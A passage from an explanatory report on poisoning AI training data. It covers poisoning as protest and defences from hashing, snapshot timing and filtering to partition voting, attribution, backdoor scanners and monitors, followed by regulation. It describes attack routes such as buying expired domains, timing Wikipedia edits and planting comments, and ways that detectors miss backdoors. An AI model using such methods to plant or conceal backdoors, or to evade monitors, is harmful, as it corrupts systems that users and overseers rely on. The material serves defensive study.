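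Companies also correct individual answers when journalists report them. After NPR told Microsoft about questions that Bing's AI summaries had answered incorrectly, those questions no longer produced a summary. This protects users, but it makes the original result harder to reproduce.

Developers could search their own training data, but they rarely discuss what they find. Rambler notes that OpenAI is one of the few companies to have acknowledged that its crawlers encounter poisoned content. That acknowledgement does not show whether any of the content has affected a model.

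### Poisoning as protest

Defenders of these methods argue that AI companies took their work without asking and left them no other effective way to refuse. Crawlers can ignore robots.txt, and some conceal their identity. The IETF slides describe crawlers from Alibaba, the Chinese company behind the Qwen models, that were disguised as an ordinary Chrome browser arriving from Google. A site owner who has barred Alibaba's crawlers by name can't easily stop crawlers disguised this way.

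The Nightshade team hopes that such tools will encourage AI developers to license images. The creator of one scraper trap, called Aaron in Ars Technica's *AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers*, similarly hopes that companies will ask permission or pay more for training data. Critics told him he was wasting energy, and he replied that AI companies would use enormous amounts of it whatever he did. This defence is weak because his trap adds to the energy they use.

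In *AI poisoning*, Wilkowski (2026) discusses a suggestion that poisoning could be a form of civil disobedience, but doubts that it is real resistance to the exploitation of creative work. Civil disobedience is usually public so that others can judge the protesters' reasons, whereas poison works best if nobody notices it.

Poisoning can also hurt people uninvolved in the original grievance. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns of a huge risk of collateral damage. The rabies story misled people who used DuckDuckGo, a much smaller company than the protesters' main targets. Small developers may also suffer more from poisoned pages in public archives, because they depend on those archives and have fewer staff to check them.

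These objections apply much more to false stories on public forums than to altered pictures or traps. Anyone can come across a false story, including people who never use AI. An altered picture looks normal to human visitors and does harm only if someone trains a model on it. A trap mostly affects crawlers, though it may also catch search engine and archive crawlers that the site owner doesn't object to.

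Poison that developers can easily filter out does little harm to their users, but it also puts little pressure on developers to pay for data. Traps are a partial exception, because a crawler's operator pays to download the pages even if filters discard them all. The site owner also pays to serve them, and the fictitious company's site handled about 1,500 requests a second at its busiest.

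## Preventing and detecting poisoned data

A developer can try to keep poisoned data out at collection, remove it during curation, limit its influence during training or look for its effects in the finished model. Souly and colleagues argue that these defences have to work even when the number of poisoned documents stays constant as the corpus grows. If 250 documents are enough to plant a backdoor, a defence that catches half of an attacker's 1,000 documents still leaves enough to plant one.

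### Hashes, snapshots and signatures

Carlini and colleagues recommend that maintainers of datasets distributed as lists of URLs publish a cryptographic hash of every file, computed when they first collect it. If the download program discards files that don't match their hashes, a domain's new owner can't get replacement images into the dataset, provided the original files were genuine. Hashes take little computation, but the check also rejects harmlessly altered files, which is probably why most of the CC-3M images still online would fail it.

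A perceptual hash stays nearly the same when someone resizes or compresses an image, so using one would keep most of the harmless files. But an attacker can adjust a poisoned image until its perceptual hash matches the original's, so Carlini and colleagues conclude that switching to perceptual hashes wouldn't meaningfully prevent the attack. Maintainers could instead distribute the images themselves, as the photo dataset YFCC100M does, but this isn't realistic for datasets like LAION-5B. A possible compromise is to check exact hashes only on domains that have changed hands since the maintainer compiled the list, though this would miss hacked sites.

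For Wikipedia, the defence is to make snapshots harder to time. If the software copied articles in random order, an attacker would have to keep a false edit in place for the whole snapshot to be sure of getting it in. Carlini and colleagues estimate the share of articles this would protect as

1 − (average time to undo a bad edit) ÷ (length of the snapshot)

With an average of 2.5 hours and a snapshot that takes 24 hours, this is about 90%. Using a random order adds almost no time, since the snapshot already takes nearly a day.

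Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot for a day, apply any corrections that trusted moderators make in that time, and then release it. It would ignore other users' changes during the delay, because an attacker could otherwise use that time to delete good text. Carlini and colleagues estimate that if Wikipedia waited a day instead of five minutes, only a fifth as many bad edits would survive. Both methods work less well for articles that get little attention and for languages with few moderators. They also fail against false claims that no editor recognises. The random order gives less protection if an attacker uses many accounts to restore deleted edits.

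Digital signatures can protect the record of provenance. Each group that processes a dataset could sign a statement containing the hashes of the files it received, the changes it made and the hashes of the files it passed on. A developer could then find the step at which a file changed. Carlini and colleagues also suggest public logs like those that record websites' security certificates, so that a hacked maintainer couldn't quietly send one developer a different dataset from everyone else's. However, a signature only shows who supplied a file and that it hasn't changed since. It could help a developer trace a dangerous instruction about bicycle brakes to the contractor who signed it, but it wouldn't show that the instruction was dangerous.

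None of this works well for Common Crawl, because nobody has a trusted original of the web to compare it with. Carlini and colleagues suggest that developers could trust only material that appears on many sites, which would force an attacker to poison more of them. The Pravda network, with more than 190 sites, shows that a determined group can spread material that widely. The rule would also discard true information that only one site publishes.

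### Curation that looks for poison

Dolma 3's filters evaluate an article and the comments below it as one text. Graf and colleagues propose extracting comments separately, and either removing them or filtering them more strictly. Only 3.4% of the pages in their sample had comments, so a developer could remove all comments without losing much text. Forums are harder to handle because users' posts are the main content and often contain useful explanations. Removing comments also doesn't protect against pages that the attacker owns.

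Developers could also give less weight to pages that let people post without an account, or compare copies of a page from different crawls and flag new comments. Most new comments are harmless, so Graf and colleagues treat them as a sign of higher risk, not proof of poisoning. Developers would have to compare the copies before deduplication, since a pipeline like Dolma 3's keeps only the latest version of a page. The comparison doesn't work for pages the crawler has visited only once, or for planted comments that have been up long enough to no longer count as new.

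Changes to website software could also help prevent poisoning. WordPress was present on 85.2% of the pages with comments, and its default settings allowed anonymous comments when Graf and colleagues tested it on their own computers. Requiring an account or limiting how fast people can post would reduce the number of pages open to an attacker. Making either measure a WordPress default could affect many sites whose owners will never think about AI training data.

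A filter for poisoned documents can wrongly remove many clean ones and still leave nearly all of the dataset. Suppose a filter catches 90% of poisoned documents and wrongly removes 0.1% of clean ones. In Dolma 3's pool of 9.7 billion web documents, it would delete 9.7 million clean documents. If an attacker had planted 250 documents, 25 would remain, well below the 100 that failed to create a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. The filter wouldn't prevent the attack, however, because an attacker who got ten times as many documents (2,500) past the other filters would still have 250 left.

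The 90% is only an assumption, and how much a real filter could catch would depend on the poison. Software can look for gibberish, or for a rare string that appears on many unrelated pages, but a fluent claim that one car is better than another contains nothing unusual. Well-written indirect poison would be even harder to find, because the planted behaviour doesn't appear in the text.

Quality classifiers are a weak defense against poisoning because they remove planted comments at about the same rate as genuine ones. A developer who used a stricter quality threshold to cut 250 poisoned documents to fewer than 100 would also discard about 60% of the corpus.

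### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Some defences limit the effect of poisoned data that gets into the training set. In *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020), Levine and Feizi divide the training data into separate parts and train one model on each. A hash of each item's content determines which part it goes into, so adding an item doesn't move any of the others. The models then vote on each input, and the most common answer becomes the output.

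One poisoned item can enter only one part, so it can change at most one vote. The number of added or removed items that an answer is certain to withstand is

(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up − t) ÷ 2, rounded down

where t is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 if it would go to the winner. Suppose 50 models vote 35 to 15 that a picture shows a stop sign. Each poisoned item can at worst move one vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. Ten items could make it 25 to 25. If ties go to the original winner, the answer withstands exactly 10 poisoned items, and otherwise it withstands 9. Altering an existing item counts as two changes, because it removes the item from one part and may put the new version into another.

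This is a mathematical guarantee, so it holds even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that it also covers backdoors, provided the trigger can't fool a model trained without poisoned data.

The guarantee comes with lower accuracy because each model learns from only a small part of the data. The table shows results from Levine and Feizi for handwritten digits, small photographs and German traffic signs. The last column gives the number of changes to the training data that could be made with at least half of the test images still classified correctly.

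| Task | Training images | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 60,000 | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Digits (MNIST) | 60,000 | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 50,000 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 50,000 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 50,000 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |
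| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 39,209 | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 39,209 | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

Digits are easy to recognise, so even models trained on 20 images each can outvote those corrupted by a large attack. For photographs and traffic signs, adding more models reduced both accuracy and protection, because badly trained models disagree and the winning answer leads by only a narrow margin of votes.

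### Why voting doesn't scale to pretraining

Even if all the models agree, a vote can withstand at most half as many poisoned items as there are models. A guarantee against 250 documents therefore requires at least 500 models. Splitting Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens into 500 parts would leave each model 11.8 billion tokens, about the amount that Souly and colleagues used for their smallest model. By the Chinchilla law, training a 7-billion-parameter model on that many tokens instead of all 5.9 trillion would raise its perplexity from about 7.3 to about 12.1. Voting might recover some of the loss, but the developer would have to run all 500 models to generate each token.

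The models' predictions would also rarely agree so completely, since most sentences can continue in several reasonable ways. If 200 of the 500 models predicted one word and 150 predicted another, the result would withstand at most 25 poisoned documents.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) suggests that no other defence can do much better than voting in general. The conjecture is that if a learner needs n clean examples to be accurate, the largest number of poisoned examples that any defence can tolerate in a training set of N examples is proportional to N/n. The paper proves this for several cases and shows that voting comes within a constant factor of the limit if the models learn efficiently enough. For example, if a useful language model needs a trillion tokens, Olmo 3's corpus could train about five models, whose vote could withstand two poisoned documents.

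The conjecture is that a larger corpus makes a stronger defence possible. Souly and colleagues found that a larger corpus didn't help, but their result is compatible with the conjecture because they trained one model on all the data, without a defence that uses the extra text.

The guarantee is also very pessimistic, since it assumes that a single poisoned document can take over a model. If 250 poisoned documents were spread evenly over five models, each would train on about 50, too few to plant Souly and colleagues' backdoor. A vote among the five models might therefore stop such an attack. But the developer would have no guarantee, and an attacker who placed 250 documents in each of three parts of the training data would control the majority. The developer would also still have to train each model on a fifth of the text and run all five.

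### Voting in fine-tuning

Voting is more practical for fine-tuning, where datasets are small and the models have already learned the language. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extends voting from classification to written answers. The main difficulty is that changing one word affects all the words after it, so the paper offers two kinds of guarantee. "Stability" means that poison can't change any token in an answer, and "validity" means that it can't produce a particular harmful output. Validity is often more useful, since a change to the opening words of advice about brakes doesn't matter if the advice stays safe.

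The largest test used 50,000 examples of agents choosing tools, split into 500 parts of 100, with a copy of a 1-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on each part. The models' vote chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. For the median test case, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the dataset, to make the agent call a different tool. Running the models one after another on a single GPU took 150 seconds per answer instead of 0.3. Parallel hardware could reduce the time, but it would cost more. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made answers about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the minimum for the median case fell to 163 examples.

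This protects only against poisoned fine-tuning data. All 500 models start as copies of the same pretrained model, so if that model has a backdoor, they may all have it.

Guarantees for longer answers are much weaker. Ghitu and Wicker also split a preference dataset into 20 parts. With simple voting, they could guarantee that one poisoned example wouldn't change the first tokens of a 1-billion-parameter model's answer, for an average of six tokens. With nine poisoned examples, the average fell to half a token.

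The vote did better against an actual attack on 10% of the preference data. In the worst case tested, it reduced the attack success rate from 48.9% to 5.7%. The mathematical guarantee doesn't explain this, because poison on that scale would reach all 20 parts. It may be because each model learned from only a twentieth of the poisoned examples, and the number of poisoned examples seems to matter more than their share of the data.

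### Tracing a behaviour to its source

If users report that a finished model gives dangerous advice about brakes, the developer can search the training data for similar text and estimate how much each document contributed. The dot product of a document's gradient and the gradient of the dangerous advice shows roughly how much a training step on that document made the advice more likely. The documents with the largest totals over the course of training are the most likely sources. Calculating this for billions of documents would take a lot of computation, so a developer would probably use a text search to narrow the list first. The calculation should in principle also identify indirect poison, which works by matching gradients and can't be found by a text search. However, the developer can't begin the calculation until somebody has noticed the behaviour.

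Attribution methods can also help detect backdoored answers as a model produces them. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) compares one such method with detectors that look for unusual patterns inside the model. It uses AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen normal one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. All the methods scored above 0.94 on a simple trigger that the model had learned well. The detectors that rely on internal patterns had more difficulty with a trigger that depended on context.

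### Searching for an unknown trigger

According to *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, defences that work after training generally require full access to the model and a small set of clean data. A customer who can only send requests to a commercial model can't use them.

Microsoft's scanner, Trigger in the Haystack, relies on the tendency of models to memorise some of their training data. It samples text from the suspect model, which may reproduce pieces of the poisoned examples, and then tries to reconstruct the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that always produce the same output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The scanner did somewhat worse on six models with backdoors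 that made them write insecure code, which can take many forms. It recovered a working trigger for most of them, but not all. The 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false alarm rate, since a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

Sampling may also work badly if the trigger isn't a fixed string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this with a backdoor that responds to an obsessive tone about a fictional series. Only 1 of 512 samples from the model was related to the backdoor, and it wouldn't have triggered it. That sample stood out when the researchers compared how the suspect model and another model processed the same texts, so sampling may still be useful if a developer has a better way to sort the results.

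Another approach is to look for traces of a backdoor in a model's parameters. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) measures how fine-tuning changed them, and flags a model if the result exceeds the highest value for a set of clean models. The method flagged every backdoored model in the study, but in one test it also flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. After adjusting for the overall size of the changes, the method no longer flagged those two and still caught every backdoor in that test. The original false alarm rate was based only on models trained in the same way, so developers who use different settings shouldn't rely on it.

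The margin between backdoored and clean models also shrank outside SmolLM2, the model the researchers had used to develop the method. Backdoored versions of SmolLM2 scored 2.2 to 12.3 times the alarm threshold. Backdoored Qwen models scored 1.34 to 4.52 times the threshold, which the researchers had set using a single clean model.

### Monitoring a model in use

A company can also watch for triggers while people use the model. *SpecGuard* (2026) adapts a common technique for speeding up answers, in which a small draft model proposes the next few tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them. A trigger makes the large model's output differ from the draft model's proposals, so the large model rejects more of them. In the main experiments, at most 0.3% of requests with a trigger looked normal. Most false alarms came from short, harmless answers. The method works less well if the trigger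 only sometimes sets off the backdoor, because a request that doesn't set it off looks normal.

It could also miss an attack if the draft model has the same backdoor, since both models would then agree on the malicious answer. This is a serious risk with poisoned web data because developers may train both models on the same corpus, and Souly and colleagues found that the same number of documents could poison small and large models. A draft model trained on different data would be safer.

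False alarms matter more when screening prompts than when curating training data. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested a detector for models that write by filling in hidden words instead of going from left to right. Its target false alarm rate was 5%, and on clean models it wrongly flagged between 5.2% and 7.6% of prompts. At those rates, a service with a million prompts a day would get at least 52,000 false alarms daily. If 100 of those prompts contained a trigger and the detector caught them all, fewer than 1 in 500 alarms would be real. That is too many alarms for a team to review, but a company might send the flagged prompts to a different model for a second answer.

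Some detectors use only a model's internal state. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites simple classifiers that predicted when backdoored models were about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 0.99. They worked even when built from general examples that didn't contain the trigger. The models were backdoored for research, so the results may not carry over to backdoors introduced through web text.

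### Removing a backdoor

Further training on clean data weakens some backdoors, but slowly and unpredictably. Targeted latent adversarial training is a more direct method, in which researchers disturb the model's internal state in ways that tend to bring out bad behaviour and train the model to behave well anyway. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that this improved backdoor removal when the trigger was unknown, but warns that it isn't a general guarantee.

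Retraining from scratch is the most reliable remedy, but only if the developer has found the poisoned documents. Otherwise the new model will learn the same backdoor from them. Retraining also costs as much as the original training run.

Resuming training from an earlier checkpoint might save part of this cost. If 250 poisoned documents were spread evenly through training, the model would have seen about 100 of them after 40% of the run. Souly and colleagues found no working backdoor with 100 poisoned documents, so the developer could remove the remaining ones and resume from that checkpoint. This is a rough estimate for one kind of backdoor, and the model might already have learned part of the behaviour.

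### Official guidance

In May 2025, the US agencies CISA, NSA and FBI published *AI Data Security* with the cyber agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the UK. This voluntary guidance describes attackers buying expired domains and timing edits before a snapshot. It recommends hashes, digital signatures and a signed provenance record that allows new entries but no changes to old ones. These measures are much the same as those Carlini and colleagues proposed, and are also weak against false text that was in the data from the start.

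NIST's updated taxonomy of attacks, published in March 2025, classes data poisoning of generative AI as a supply chain attack, alongside tampering with the models that developers build on. NIST recommends checking downloaded data against published hashes. It also advises developers to treat a model as an untrusted part of a larger system, so that a bad output can do less damage. This helps even if nobody finds the backdoor. For example, an agent that needs a person's approval before it deletes files is less dangerous if poisoned data has changed its behaviour.

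### The law in Europe and California

The EU's AI Act deals with poisoning most directly in its rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 10 requires developers to manage the origin and preparation of their data and make it as free of errors as possible. Article 15 requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. The Act doesn't set a maximum poison rate or require a particular test.

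These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

Separate rules require developers of general-purpose models, which include most large language models, to publish a summary of the training data. This duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. In the European Commission's template, developers list the main datasets and, for material they crawled, the top 10% of domain names by amount of content. Small companies can list fewer domains. The summary could show that a developer used a propaganda site large enough to make the list, but not whether somebody had planted comments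 on a cycling site, because it doesn't identify individual pages.

California's training data law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their datasets, including the sources or owners, when the developers collected the data and whether they cleaned it. The law doesn't require them to check the data for poisoning. Like the European summary, it is mainly useful to people who want to know whether a company used their work.

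### Does openness help attackers?

Graf and colleagues warn that publishing training data and filters may make developers easier to attack, because an attacker can study the sources and test text against the filters before posting it. Nobody has measured how large this advantage is. It may be small for comments, since Graf and colleagues also found that whether a comment survives depends mostly on the page it appears on. An attacker who knows the sources could still concentrate on them. The threat may be worse in languages with little text online, where fewer pages are needed to make up a large share of the text.

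Souly and colleagues justify publishing research on attacks by arguing that an attacker has to choose the poisoned samples first, while a defender can examine both the data and the model afterwards. The same argument supports making training data public. Researchers could find a page from a crawler trap in FineWeb, and Chinese state media in CulturaX, only because both corpora are public. If a company keeps its corpus secret, only its own staff can make such discoveries.

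How a developer publishes its training data matters more than whether it does. Once a finished corpus is released with hashes, nobody can change it unnoticed, and anyone can search it for poison. Publishing a list of web addresses without hashes is much riskier, because attackers can see which domains to buy while later users are still downloading from them. Details of future crawls and of filters for catching poison also help attackers more than outside researchers. A developer could keep those details private and publish the corpus after training, which would probably help defenders more than attackers. The summaries required in Europe and California reveal far less than the full corpus would, so they give outsiders little help in finding poison.
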